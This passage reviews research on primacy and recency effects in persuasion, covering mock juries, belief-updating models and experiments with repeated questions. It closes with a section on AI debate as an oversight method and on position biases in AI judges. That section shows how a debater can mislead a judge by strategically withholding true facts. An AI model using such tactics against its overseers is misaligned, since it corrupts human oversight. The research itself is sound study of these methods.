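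When arguments were grouped, people who were more motivated to think were more prone to primacy than less motivated people, but they were less prone to it when arguments were ungrouped.

Grouping could have this effect because the labels show a thoughtful reader where one side's case ends. By then the reader has formed an opinion from a complete case, and the next label is a warning that the arguments to come are from the other side. Without labels, there is no natural point at which to settle on an opinion, so a careful reader keeps weighing the arguments until the end. A careless reader may form an impression from the opening lines of unlabelled text and skim the rest. A new heading brings back some of this reader's attention, which gives the second side a chance to be remembered better because it is more recent.

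This would explain much of the conflict, because the experiments on hurry and tiredness mostly asked for an impression of one person, without presenting arguments for two sides. The table sorts six of the experiments this way.

| Experiment | What people judged | Two clear sides? | Who showed more primacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haugtvedt and Wegener | An issue | Yes | People with a personal stake |
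| Kassin and colleagues | An ambiguous confession | Yes | People who enjoy thinking |
| Mozuraitis and colleagues | Two policies | Yes | No clear difference |
| Kruglanski and Freund | A person | No | People short of time |
| Webster and colleagues | A person | No | Tired people |
| Smith | An athlete | No | People motivated to think |

Four of the six rows fit the grouping explanation. The last row is the clearest exception, and comes from the doctoral thesis *Order effects in assessments of sporting ability* (Smith, 2009; not the Smith of the encyclopedia article). Smith showed ultimate frisbee players footage of a player catching and throwing. Half saw the successful attempts first and half saw the unsuccessful ones first. When viewers gave one rating at the end, only those with high motivation to think showed primacy. The clips were a single stream about one person, so the grouping explanation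 predicts the opposite, more primacy among the less motivated.

Smith also tested accountability and found primacy whether or not viewers were accountable for their ratings, which does not match Tetlock's result. In another of Smith's experiments, viewers did an unrelated task halfway through the footage, and recency replaced primacy. The same thing had happened when Luchins's readers did arithmetic between two descriptions of a stranger. A pause alone evidently doesn't have the effect of a label, since it favored the later information.

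Rating an athlete differs greatly from choosing between two advocates, so these results may not apply well to a courtroom or a debate. The experiments on hurried and tired people have the same limitation. If judging a person is a different task from judging an argument, Kruglanski's findings do not contradict Haugtvedt and Wegener's, and the conflict that grouping was meant to resolve mostly disappears.

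### Opposing political messages received weeks apart

In all these experiments, the second message came within minutes of the first. Voters are more likely to hear the two sides of an issue weeks apart. Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied this situation in two experiments published in 2010.

One of them concerned the Patriot Act, the American law that widened the government's surveillance powers after the attacks of September 2001. The message in favour emphasised fighting terrorism, and the message against emphasised civil liberties. Some participants received both messages in one session, and others received them in separate sessions.

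Messages that people received together cancelled each other out. When days or weeks separated them, most people gave more weight to the later message, because the effect of the earlier one had worn off. The three timing experiments, which used a lawsuit instead of a political question, also found recency after an interval. If a message's effect halves every week, only an eighth of it remains after three weeks, and a listener with no resistance leans towards the last speaker by 0.875 of a message's initial effect.

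Not everyone followed this pattern. Chong and Druckman asked some participants to judge how much each statement raised or lowered their support for the law, and others to judge the style of its language. Those who evaluated the statements as they read held more stable opinions and gave more weight to the earlier message, while those who focused on the language were more easily moved by the latest one.

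The groups differed in whether they formed an opinion about the law while reading. They may not have differed in effort, since judging how a statement affects one's support is a light task and judging its style may take just as much work. The result therefore doesn't confirm that people who think harder resist the second speaker. In the small model, forming an opinion raises *p*, the share of the first message's push that survives, because an opinion can outlast the arguments behind it.

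This may also explain why Engel and colleagues saw so little change when they asked participants for a leaning halfway through the case of Hans H. Only minutes passed between the two halves of the evidence, so an early opinion had little fading to prevent, whereas a great deal fades over several weeks. If this is right, asking people for an early opinion should help the first speaker more as the interval between the speakers grows. An experimenter could test this by asking half the audience for an early opinion and varying the interval.

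*Counter-Framing Effects*, a later working paper by Chong and Druckman, examined differences among people rather than the instructions they received. A *frame* is the consideration a message emphasizes, such as safety or liberty, and a *counter-frame* is the opponent's alternative. In an experiment that also ran over time, people motivated to form strong opinions in response to the initial frames tended to defend those opinions against counter-frames. They concluded that the best strategy for answering an opponent depends on the audience.

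A campaign usually addresses both kinds of people and seldom knows which is which. Since most people in the 2010 experiments went with the later message, a campaign with a single message is safer sending it late. Sending it early helps only if the audience will decide right away.

### Does thought explain the earlier conflicts?

Haugtvedt and Wegener argued that differences in thought could also explain the results of older experiments. This is hard to check, because the older experimenters rarely measured how much their audiences thought. Lund's students may have cared more about political rights than Hovland and Mandell's subjects cared about their topics, and so thought harder. But if the only evidence that Lund's students thought hard is that they showed primacy, the explanation is circular.

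A mixed audience makes the problem worse. If half of a jury pool shows 10 points of primacy and the other half 10 points of recency, the average effect is zero, and an experimenter who has not measured how much the jurors thought will report that order made no difference. Johnson's students, who showed neither effect, could have been such a mixture, or order could equally well have had no influence on any of them. Testing a theory that allows primacy, recency and no effect requires evidence besides the order effect itself.

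Researchers can test how much an audience is thinking by varying the quality of the arguments. People who are thinking about a message find strong arguments much more persuasive than weak ones, while people who are not thinking about it respond to both in much the same way. If half of each audience heard weak versions of the speeches, the gap in persuasion between strong and weak versions would measure how much thought the audience was giving, whatever order the speeches came in. Saad found that jurors high in need for cognition followed argument strength, as one would expect if they were thinking harder.

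Some mock-jury results are hard to reconcile with the account even without such a measure. A criminal trial has two labelled sides, and judges have the training and ability to follow the arguments, so the account seems to predict primacy. But the Polish judges Wojciechowski and colleagues tested showed recency. A defender could say that the judges were filling in a booklet at home, with nobody's liberty at stake, and did not think very hard. That may be right, but then the account predicts primacy in real trials and recency in most experiments about them, so the experiments can no longer test it.

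Replication results are mixed. Haugtvedt and Wegener found the reversal in both of their experiments, Kassin and colleagues and Qiu and Wang found it with different materials, and it also appeared in the 2001 studies with grouped arguments. Wegener worked on both the 1994 and the 2001 studies, so they are not fully independent. The reversal did not appear in one small published experiment and two dissertations. Dissertations with disappointing results often go unpublished, so there may be more of them than the published literature suggests.

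The evidence is stronger for recency among people who think little than for primacy among people who think hard. Weak readers and jurors with a low need for cognition favored the later side in several of these experiments, and most of Chong and Druckman's participants did so over longer intervals. Careful thinkers favored the earlier side in some experiments, and in the others they usually showed no order effect.

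## Hogarth and Einhorn's model: judging step by step or only at the end

Researchers who study order effects also have to decide when to ask people for their opinions. In a *step-by-step judgment*, people revise and report their opinion after each piece of evidence. In an *end-of-sequence judgment*, they give one opinion after hearing everything. Because of this difference, two experiments can use the same speeches on equally thoughtful audiences and still find different order effects.

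The recency effect that Norman Anderson found in 1959, and Furnham later replicated, came from step-by-step judgments. In Anderson's *Test of a Model for Opinion Change*, people acting as jurors received prosecution and defence evidence in different orders and gave a new judgment after each statement.

Anderson spent much of his later career on a simple account of how opinions move, which Schlottmann (2018), in *How Children Form and Update Beliefs from an Evidence Series*, sets out as a running average. Each new item pulls the opinion part of the way towards the position that the item supports:

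new opinion = old opinion + weight × (item's position − old opinion)

Suppose the weight is 0.6 and a juror starts at a 50% probability of guilt. A statement pointing to certain guilt (100%) moves the juror 60% of the way there, to 80%. A statement pointing to certain innocence (0%) then moves the juror 60% of the way to 0%, to 32%. The weights in the final opinion are 0.6 for the second statement, 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4) for the first, and 0.16 for the starting opinion. Each new statement reduces the weight of the earlier ones, so the last one counts most.

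Schlottmann points out that giving more weight to recent information can be a useful habit, because the world changes and newer information can correct an outdated opinion. This makes sense for judging whether a shop is still good, but less so in a trial, because whether the accused committed the crime does not change between the prosecutor's speech and the defence lawyer's.

### The belief-adjustment model

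Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn turned this line of work into a general theory in *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992). Their *belief-adjustment model* was meant to predict when people show primacy, recency or no order effect.

Let *S* be the strength of someone's belief in a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and let *s* be the strength of a new piece of evidence, also from 0 to 1. The step-by-step rule has two parts:

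- after evidence against the claim, the new belief is *S* − *S* × *s*
- after evidence for the claim, the new belief is *S* + (1 − *S*) × *s*

In Hogarth and Einhorn's model, a given piece of evidence against a claim reduces belief in it by a fixed share, and a given piece of evidence for the claim closes a fixed share of the gap between current belief and certainty. A strong belief therefore loses more from the same contrary evidence than a weak one does, and gains less from the same support. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *INFORMATION SEQUENCE, RESPONSE MODE AND ASSET VALUATION JUDGMENT*, describe this as a contrast or surprise effect.

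Here is what happens to someone who starts at 0.5 and receives one item on each side, both with a strength of 0.6:

| Order | Start | After the first item | After the second item |
|---|---|---|---|
| For, then against | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Against, then for | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.68 |

Belief in the claim ends 0.36 higher when the supporting evidence comes second, which is a large recency effect. The opposing evidence lowers belief by 0.48 when belief starts at 0.80, but by only 0.30 when it starts at 0.50.

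The gap of 0.36 is the square of 0.6, and it would be the same from any starting belief. Writing out both orders shows why:

- for, then against: (*S* + (1 − *S*)*s*) × (1 − *s*) = *S*(1 − *s*)² + *s*(1 − *s*)
- against, then for: *S*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *S*(1 − *s*)) × *s* = *S*(1 − *s*)² + *s*

The starting belief appears only in the term *S*(1 − *s*)², which is the same in both lines, so subtracting the first line from the second leaves *s* − *s*(1 − *s*) = *s*². Someone who starts at 0.1 ends at about 0.26 or 0.62, depending on the order, and someone who starts at 0.9 ends at about 0.38 or 0.74.

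If the two items differ in strength, the same algebra gives a gap equal to the product of their strengths. An advocate with a strong case (0.6) facing a weak one (0.1) gains only 0.06 by speaking last. In the model, order matters most when both sides have a strong case.

If one item of evidence raises a juror's belief from 0.5 to 0.8 and an equally strong item then supports the other side, a Bayesian juror returns to 0.5, while the juror in the model falls to 0.32. The difference is larger for people who are nearly certain. From 0.95, the same contrary item lowers the Bayesian's belief to about 0.83 and the model juror's to 0.38. A Bayesian at 0.95 has strong grounds for that belief, which one contrary item cannot cancel, whereas in the model contrary evidence lowers the strongest beliefs the most.

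Hogarth and Einhorn's rule gives the same numbers as the running average for items that point to complete certainty, but different numbers for moderate evidence. Suppose a juror is at 80% and hears a witness whose account, taken alone, would suggest a 60% probability of guilt. The running average lowers the juror's belief towards 60%, while Hogarth and Einhorn's rule raises it, because the testimony still supports guilt. They kept the running average for tasks in which people estimate a quantity, and used their own rule for tasks in which people evaluate whether a claim is true.

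In the model, order makes no difference when all the evidence points the same way. Two supporting items of strengths *s* and *t* reduce the room above the belief from 1 − *S* to (1 − *S*)(1 − *s*)(1 − *t*), whichever comes first. The model therefore predicts recency when the evidence conflicts but not when it agrees, whereas a general tendency to favour the latest information would produce recency in both cases.

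The prediction interested accounting researchers because auditors gather evidence about a company's books piece by piece and revise their views as they go. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applied an early version of the model to auditors and, as its title indicates, found recency effects. Many accounting experiments followed, and *Belief Revision in Accounting* (2005) reviews studies that used the model.

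*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports a more exact test. People who received inconsistent evidence showed recency, and more so when the conflicting items were further apart in value. The product rule implies roughly this, since items that are further apart are stronger in opposite directions. Recency persisted after training that was partly meant to help people understand the task, so confusion about the instructions probably did not cause it.

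Practice with feedback did not remove order effects either. In the three experiments of *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010), participants went through a series of rounds. In each round they saw two clues about an aircraft, its route and its identification signal, classified it as hostile or commercial, stated how sure they were, and then learned the right answer. The results generally agreed with Hogarth and Einhorn's predictions. This is a harder test than a summary of a court trial, because participants, unlike jurors, could learn from experience how much each clue was worth.

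### Breaking speeches into turns

Under the rule, the gap between the two orders also shrinks when the sides alternate in shorter turns. Suppose each side has a case of total strength 0.6. If each side presents its whole case at once, the gap is 0.36. If the sides split their cases in half and alternate, the gap falls to about 0.19, and with four turns each it falls to about 0.10.

(Splitting a case into equal parts does not mean dividing 0.6 by the number of parts. Two items that together have a strength of 0.6 must each have a strength of about 0.37, because the second works only on what the first has left.)

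Only the last speaker's final short turn then goes unanswered. In the case of Hans H., the group that saw incriminating and exonerating evidence mixed together convicted at a rate between those of the two groups that saw it in blocks. The model implies a result in this direction, although the mixed group saw only one particular mixture. The calculation also assumes that people judge after every turn, whether or not anyone asks them to.

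### One judgment at the end

Hogarth and Einhorn thought that people who know they need to give only one answer might combine the evidence into a single overall impression and use it to adjust their initial position once. If they have no opinion to begin with, the first item can supply the starting position.

A simplified example shows how this produces primacy. Suppose two items support a claim, each pointing to a belief of 0.8, and two oppose it, each pointing to 0.2. A listener who hears the supporting side first starts at 0.8. The other three items average 0.4, so if the listener moves halfway towards that average, the final belief is 0.6. A listener who hears the opposing side first starts at 0.2, the other three items average 0.6, and the final belief is 0.4. Final belief in the claim is therefore 0.2 higher when the supporting side goes first.

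If both listeners moved three-quarters of the way, they would give all four items equal weight and end at 0.5. Listeners who adjust less than that show primacy, and those who adjust more show recency.

Waiting until the end to weigh the evidence requires people to keep all of it in mind. Hogarth and Einhorn expected people to do this in simple tasks, where each item is a single familiar piece of information. In complex tasks, where the items are long or unfamiliar, they expected people to save effort by updating their opinion as they went along, even if nobody asked for it until the end. A judgment given only at the end would then show recency too.

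The length of the series matters too, because people become less sensitive to new evidence as they tire or as their opinion comes to rest on more information. The full model multiplies each item's strength by this sensitivity. If the first item has an effective strength of *a* and the second has an effective strength of *b*, the order effect becomes *b* − *a* + *ab*. When both are 0.6, the effect is 0.36, as before. If sensitivity halves between the items, the second item's strength drops to 0.3 and the order effect is −0.12, which is primacy. With a first item of 0.6, recency changes to primacy when the second item's strength falls below 0.375, a loss of more than 37.5%.

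The table gives the resulting predictions for conflicting evidence. Hogarth and Einhorn counted up to 12 items as a short series and 17 or more as a long one.

| Task | Series | Step-by-step judgment | End-of-sequence judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Short | Recency | Primacy |
| Complex | Short | Recency | Recency |
| Simple or complex | Long | Shift towards primacy | Shift towards primacy |

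The model makes a prediction for almost any experiment, but its predictions are useful only if researchers can classify the experiment before seeing its results. The distinction between simple and complex tasks makes this difficult, because a two-page summary of a burglary is complex compared with a pair of adjectives but simple compared with a real trial. When people judge only at the end, an experimenter can therefore call the task complex after finding recency or simple after finding primacy.

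The rule also uses the number of items but not the time between them, so it cannot explain why a week between the speeches helped the last speaker in the vaporizer trial, or why a week between the last speech and the judgment helped the first.

### Children, Santa's files and buried treasure

Schlottmann compared the two ways of judging in a simple task. Eighty children, aged about 6 or 9, saw cards bearing either a gold star or a black dot. In one version, the cards came from Santa's records, and each showed whether a child in a story had been nice or naughty in one month. In the other, each card showed whether a street in a city held treasure or worthless rock. The children saw four of the twelve cards in a set, one at a time, and pointed to a place on a 35-centimetre rod to show how good the child had been all year or how much treasure the city held.

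Each child judged the same eight sequences twice. The first time, the children pointed again after every card, and the second time they judged only once, at the end. When they judged after every card, they showed strong recency, especially the younger children. When they judged only at the end, both the recency and the age difference disappeared.

This result counts against forgetting as the cause of the recency. If the children had relied on the last card because they had forgotten the earlier ones, a single judgment at the end should have shown at least as much recency, since they then had no earlier answer to rely on. Going through the sequences twice might have changed the children's judgments, so Schlottmann tested a further 16 of the older children with the two tasks in reverse order.

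The recency effect in the step-by-step task was also short-lived. Under the running average, the last item has a large weight only until the next one arrives, and Schlottmann found more stable underlying beliefs that reflected all the cards. Studies of adults in the 1970s had found much the same. When two advocates speak, however, the judgment often comes straight after the last speech, so the short life of the effect does little to help the first speaker.

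### Judging a criminal case both ways

Kerstholt and Jackson found that recency was more consistent when people judged guilt after every item than when they judged it only at the end. This supports the model only in part. The model predicts recency for a short, complex case with either method, so it explains the step-by-step result better than the end-of-case result.

Qiao and Lagnado ran the clearest test. They wrote a case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English solicitor whose conviction for killing her two baby sons was quashed by the Court of Appeal in 2003. Online, 159 people read four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence, with one side or the other first. About half judged the probability of guilt after every piece. The rest read each side's evidence as a block and judged after each block.

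Among people who judged step by step, the average probability of guilt was 0.67 when the prosecution came last and 0.48 when the defence did. Their verdicts also showed a recency effect. Among those who judged whole blocks, neither the probabilities nor the verdicts differed significantly with order.

Hogarth and Einhorn's failed prediction was that people judging a short, complex series at the end would still update piece by piece and show recency. Qiao and Lagnado suggest that people may instead have built a story out of the whole block, as Pennington and Hastie's jurors did, in which case the order of the two sides should matter little.

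Qiao and Lagnado concede that eight pieces of evidence were too few to overload anybody. But for a simple task judged only at the end, the model predicts primacy, and they did not find that either.

Qiao and Lagnado's finding of no order effect among people who judged whole blocks is uncertain. Their reported statistics imply a gap of about 5 points in the direction of recency, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the study could easily have missed a modest recency effect. The 14-point difference between the two ways of judging has a margin of error of nearly 15 points, so that contrast is also less certain than a report of recency in one group and none in the other suggests.

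In a second study, 93 people judged the first side's evidence piece by piece and the second side's as a block. The average probability of guilt was 60.7% with the prosecution last and 55.4% with the defence last, again a gap of about 5 points that was not significant. Qiao and Lagnado conclude that recency arises only when people process the *last* side's evidence step by step. This is plausible, but they did not test presenting the first side as a block and the second piece by piece. If they are right, recency should appear there too. If it did not, recency would instead depend on judging both sides step by step.

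The second study doesn't support one possible fix for the model, which is to assume that people give four pieces less total weight when they read them as a block than when they take them one at a time. Under that assumption, the first study's gaps imply an effective strength of about 0.44 for a side judged piece by piece (0.44² is about 0.19) and about 0.22 for a side judged as a block. The formula for unequal strengths then predicts about 11 points of primacy in the second study, because the first side is strong and the second weak. Qiao and Lagnado found 5 points of recency, with a margin of about 10. Both strengths are rough estimates, so this doesn't refute the idea.

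People's own ratings of the evidence also support this. At each stage, Qiao and Lagnado asked participants how likely the evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were innocent, and used the answers to calculate what a Bayesian with those views would conclude. In the second study, the calculated probability of guilt was 0.70 when the defence's block came last and 0.49 when the prosecution's did, which would have been a primacy effect of 21 points. The participants' actual judgments were 0.55 and 0.61, respectively. They moved further in response to the last block than their own ratings of it justified, perhaps because it is hard to put a single number on four pieces of evidence at once.

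People who judged each piece of evidence separately stayed close to the Bayesian figures throughout, yet they were the ones who showed the order effect. Both can be true because the calculation starts afresh at each stage from the person's latest opinion and ratings, so it can't show whether someone rates the same evidence as stronger when it comes late. Small departures at each stage, none significant alone, could also add up over eight pieces. And answering questions about likelihood may have made people reason more carefully than jurors normally would.

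Charman and colleagues (2016) and Engel and colleagues found recency in a single judgment at the end, as Hogarth and Einhorn predicted. Engel and colleagues found it even among participants who did not say halfway through which way they leaned. The most obvious difference is that Engel and colleagues showed the evidence one item at a time, whereas Qiao and Lagnado's block readers saw all of one side's evidence together. If this difference explains the results, people who receive evidence one item at a time update after each item, even if nobody asks for their opinion. Comparing the two layouts with a single verdict at the end would test this.

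Trials are more like Engel and colleagues' layout, while two written briefs are like the block layout. This suggests that Qiao and Lagnado's result is better evidence about people who read both sides' documents than about people who hear both sides speak.

### A question between two texts

In the explanations so far, a question affects how people take in the evidence. Answering it could also change the opinion itself. In *Markov versus quantum dynamic models of belief change during evidence monitoring*, Busemeyer, Kvam and Pleskac (2019) compared two models that differ on whether it does. In their experiment, people watched evidence, rated a probability, watched more evidence, and gave a second rating.

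In a Markov model, a person has a definite level of belief at each moment, which drifts as evidence comes in. A rating only reports the current level, so it should not affect a later rating. In a quantum model, which uses mathematics from physics without implying anything about physics in the brain, the belief is indefinite until the person rates it. The first rating gives the belief a definite level, and later changes start from that level, so the first rating should interfere with the second. Busemeyer and colleagues varied the time intervals to test for this interference.

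Experiments in 2026, with 1,124 people in all, tested the effect of asking a question between two opposing messages. Participants read two texts about homeopathy, which treats illness with substances so diluted that often nothing of the original remains. The order of the texts had an effect only when participants answered a question between them.

The experimenters attribute this to a wish for consistency, since people who have given an answer after the first text want their next answer to agree with it. In Hogarth and Einhorn's model, the question instead turns an end-of-sequence judgment into a step-by-step one. Both accounts explain why order made a difference only when there was a question, but a wish for consistency would favour the first text, while step-by-step judgment would favour the last.

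The consistency explanation therefore predicts primacy, and if it is right, the model predicts the wrong winner. The model fits only if we add the assumption that people resist the second text once they have answered a question. For a first text of strength 0.6, they would have to discount an equally strong second text by more than 37%, the same threshold as for a tired audience. This assumption builds the consistency explanation into the model's formula, but the original model does not explain why answering a question should have this effect.

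The consistency explanation has its own difficulties, since answering a question apparently doesn't always make people want to be consistent. Qiao and Lagnado's block readers also answered questions between the two sides, and their judgments leaned slightly towards the side they read last. In Hovland, Campbell and Brock's experiment, answering anonymously did not protect the first message's influence.

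One possible reason is that people reading about homeopathy, unlike mock jurors, don't expect to hear a second side and treat their first answer as final. Many people also already have a view of homeopathy, perhaps because they or their relatives have used it, and giving an answer about it may feel more like making a statement about themselves than guessing whether a stranger is guilty does.

Experimenters could easily separate these possibilities from the model's account by telling half the readers at the start that they will see a text on each side, and asking everyone the interim question. If readers are sticking to an answer they took to be final, the warning should shrink the first text's advantage. Under the model, there is no reason for the warning to matter, since people who answer between the texts are judging step by step with or without it.

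## AI debates: the last word in theory and before machine judges

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems by having them argue against each other in front of a human judge. Developers often train a system by rewarding results that people approve of. This works for tasks such as recommending films, but not for work too complicated for people to follow. Human experts thought some of the moves of the Go program AlphaGo looked strange or wrong, so training it on their approval would have penalised good moves. In an *AI debate*, two systems give answers to a question and argue over them, the judge picks the more convincing answer, and the system that gave it gets the reward. The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

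Many later experiments have replaced the human judge with an AI model that is weaker than the debaters. This makes order effects easier to measure. People who read the same case twice remember the first reading, which spoiled the Polish pilot study with students. A model can judge the same debate in both orders with no memory of the first reading, provided that the debate still makes sense with the sides swapped.

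### Sequential and simultaneous debates

Whether it does depends on which speeches each debater can read before writing. In a three-round *sequential debate* between A and B, A writes an opening argument, and B reads it before writing a reply. A then reads the reply before writing a second argument, and so on until B gives the last speech of the third round. B can therefore answer all three of A's speeches, while A can answer only two of B's.

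In a *simultaneous debate*, A and B write their arguments in each of three rounds without seeing the other's argument for that round. They can read the earlier rounds, so each can answer two of the opponent's speeches, and both closing speeches go unanswered. Neither side has the reply advantage, but the judge still reads a transcript in which one side's text comes first in every round.

Experimenters can swap that printed order without changing a word. B's second argument may attack A's first, but A's first is in the previous round and comes earlier in either version. Any difference between the judge's two verdicts is then an order effect. Swapping the order in a sequential debate would put B's reply above the argument it answers, so experimenters have to run the debate again with B opening, which produces different speeches from both debaters. The difference between the two runs combines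 the advantage of replying with any bias the judge has towards the side it reads last.

### What the last word is worth in theory

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, worked out how much a debater gains by going last when both debaters play perfectly. In their model, the answer to a question depends on facts that the debaters know and the judge does not. The debaters take turns revealing one fact at a time. They never lie, because the model assumes that the opponent would expose a lie and the judge would check it. The judge updates by Bayes' rule after each fact, and a debater scores by giving an answer closer to the judge's final belief than the opponent's.

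Here is an invented case, adapted from one of their question types. A room has two light switches, and the question is whether exactly one is on. Both are on, so the true answer is no. The judge thinks each switch independently has a 10% chance of being on, so the judge's starting belief in "yes" is 18% (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). One debater wants to raise that figure and the other wants to lower it. Each has a single turn and may reveal the state of one switch, whichever they choose, or mention something irrelevant, such as the colour of the door.

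Suppose the "yes" debater goes first. If it reveals that one switch is on, the judge's belief rises to 90%, but the "no" debater then reveals the other switch and the belief falls to zero. So the "yes" debater does better by mentioning the door. The "no" debater does the same, and the belief stays at 18%.

Now suppose the "no" debater goes first. If this debater reveals one switch, the judge's belief jumps to 90%, and the "yes" debater then mentions the door. If the "no" debater mentions the door, the "yes" debater reveals one switch. Either way, the judge ends at 90%.

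The facts are the same in both cases and nobody has lied, but the judge's final belief in "yes" is 72 percentage points higher when the "yes" debater speaks last. If the debaters had answered 18% and 90%, whichever spoke last would win by 0.72 on a scale from −1 to 1. A debater who gave the true answer, 0%, would lose to an opponent who answered 18%, no matter who spoke last.

With two turns each, the "no" debater can reveal both switches without any help, and the judge ends at zero whoever speaks first. Kovařík and Carey prove more generally that a debate reaches the truth if it has at least as many rounds as there are relevant facts. With fewer rounds, the result can be as wrong as possible. If a question depends on many unlikely facts that turn out to be true, each turn can swing the judge from near certainty on one side to near certainty on the other, so the last speaker wins.

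The last speaker gains by choosing a fact after seeing what the opponent has used. This resembles a recency effect, but the judge would reach the same belief from the same facts in any order. The model also assumes that the judge mistakenly ignores how debaters choose their facts. Suppose the "no" debater reveals one switch and the "yes" debater replies by talking about the door. A shrewder judge would infer that the other switch is on, because if it were off, the "yes" debater would have revealed it and settled the matter in their own favour.

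Kovařík and Carey are not much troubled by the unfairness to the first speaker, since designers can draw lots for the order or make the debaters write simultaneously. They suggest using the effect as a test. If reversing the order changes the outcome a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. The reasoning is simple. The judge's two final beliefs, 18% and 90%, can't both be close to the truth, and at least one of them must be off by 36 points or more. (Here the errors are 18 and 90 points.)

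A debate can pass this test and still be wrong. If the judge in the light-switch case starts out thinking each switch is equally likely to be on or off, revealing one switch leaves the judge's belief in "yes" at 50%. The "yes" debater never reveals a switch, so in both orders the judge ends at 50% and has learned nothing useful.

Order also makes no difference when every argument is independent evidence about the answer. Each debater then uses their strongest arguments, whatever the opponent does, and the effects on the odds multiply as they did for the Bayesian juror. Suppose there is time for one argument each. Debater A has a single argument that multiplies the odds of A's answer by 4, and debater B has three arguments that each divide them by 3. Starting from even odds, the judge ends up giving A's answer a 57% probability in either order. Hearing all four arguments would lower that to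 13%. The error comes from the time limit, so reversing the order wouldn't reveal it.

The model also leaves out anything that might favour the opening speaker, although Kovařík and Carey acknowledge in a footnote that anchoring and framing might favour that speaker in real debates.

### The second debater's wins before one machine judge

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether the second debater has an advantage in sequential debates. They used 145 questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time. The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. A weaker Anthropic model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged every debate.

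Each of the six possible pairs of models debated every question twice, with a different model opening each time, for a total of 290 debates per pair. If position made no difference, the second debater would win about 145 of them on average, and usually between about 128 and 162. In five of the six pairs, the second debater won far more often than that. The top of that range is a win rate of 56%, which is an order effect of 12 points (56% when speaking second minus 44% when speaking first), so the effects in those five pairs must have been larger.

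The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, where the second debater's lead could have been due to chance. This was also the most one-sided pair, with o3 winning 76% of the debates. When one model is much more persuasive, there are probably fewer close debates that speaking order could decide.

Carro and colleagues call this a systematic bias of the judge that doesn't depend on which models are debating. But all five pairs had the same judge and the same questions, so they are not five separate confirmations. It is also unclear from this result how much of the gain came from the judge favouring the last argument it read and how much from the extra chance to reply.

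The choice of sides raises a more serious problem. The prompts show that the opening model chose which answer to defend, and the second debater had to take the other. The researchers had already measured each model's beliefs, and they asked the opener to choose an answer to defend before a judge with a personality designed to clash with those beliefs, such as a vindictive judge for a model that put duty above revenge. The models often switched to the answer that such a judge would favor. But the judge that decided the debates had no assigned personality and was told to be objective, so the openers may have defended the less popular answer more often than not.

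Carro and colleagues argue that assignment cannot explain the imbalance, because each model argues both answers and opens at least once. But this does not always balance the order of the answers. Suppose that both models choose "ignore the cheating" to please a lenient judge. Then "ignore it" goes first and "report it" goes second in both debates. If the neutral judge thinks that teachers should report cheating, the second debater wins both times, even if speaking second gives no advantage.

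The effect could be large enough to matter. As a hypothetical example, suppose that two models choose the same answer on 70% of the questions, that the judge agrees with that answer 40% of the time, and that position makes no difference. The second debater would then win 57% of the debates, more than chance would explain. The actual judge does seem to have had strong views of its own. On an average question, it chose the same answer in about 86% of its 12 verdicts, and Carro and colleagues think that its prior beliefs played a substantial role.

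When two models chose opposite answers, each kept its answer in both debates and only who spoke first changed, so those debates were properly counterbalanced. The data are public, so someone could repeat the count using only those questions. Until then, the experiment is reasonable evidence that going second helps in sequential debates, as the theory also predicts, but it is a poor guide to the size of the advantage.

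Speaking order had little effect on which model ranked best overall, because each model opened equally often. o3 was well ahead in both the sequential debates and a set of simultaneous debates on the same questions. Only the bottom two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, swapped ranks between the two formats.

### Small judges that favoured the side printed first

The same research group avoided sequential debate in its next experiment because of this result. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran simultaneous debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 factual questions. The questions covered ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft, and each had two statements, one of them correct. The judges were humans and a range of AI models, and the AI judges saw each debate in both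 printed orders.

The researchers gave some of the AI judges a correct general belief about the topic before the debate, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft have existed, and gave others a false one. Here is how often three small open models, and the larger Claude Sonnet 4, chose the correct statement after receiving the correct general belief:

| Judge | Before the debate | Correct side printed first | Correct side printed second | Order effect |
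|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 77.0% | 94.8% | 29.3% | −65.5 (primacy) |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 81.0% | 86.5% | 53.5% | −33.0 (primacy) |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 81.5% | 89.6% | 58.6% | −31.0 (primacy) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% | 90.9% | 96.0% | +5.1 (not significant) |

(The letter B after each small model's number stands for billions of parameters, a rough measure of a model's size.)

The small models' order effects are larger than any of the percentage-point effects in the mock-jury experiments. The experimenters would have concluded that debate made Gemma much more accurate if they had always printed the correct side first, and much less accurate if they had always printed it second. The average of the two orders, 62%, is the fairest single figure, but it doesn't match Gemma's accuracy in either order.

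Kovařík and Carey's test works well here, even though they devised it for a judge whose belief doesn't depend on the order of the facts. Gemma's accuracy fell by 65.5 points when the order changed, so its verdict must have changed in at least 65.5% of the debates. With two possible answers, one of two different verdicts must be wrong, so Gemma's average error rate across both orders had to be at least about 33%. It was 38%, so the order of the arguments accounts for most of its mistakes.

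The bias did not depend on the beliefs the researchers supplied. Without a supplied belief, Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the correct side came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Models given a false belief also did better when the correct side came first, although most still got most questions wrong.

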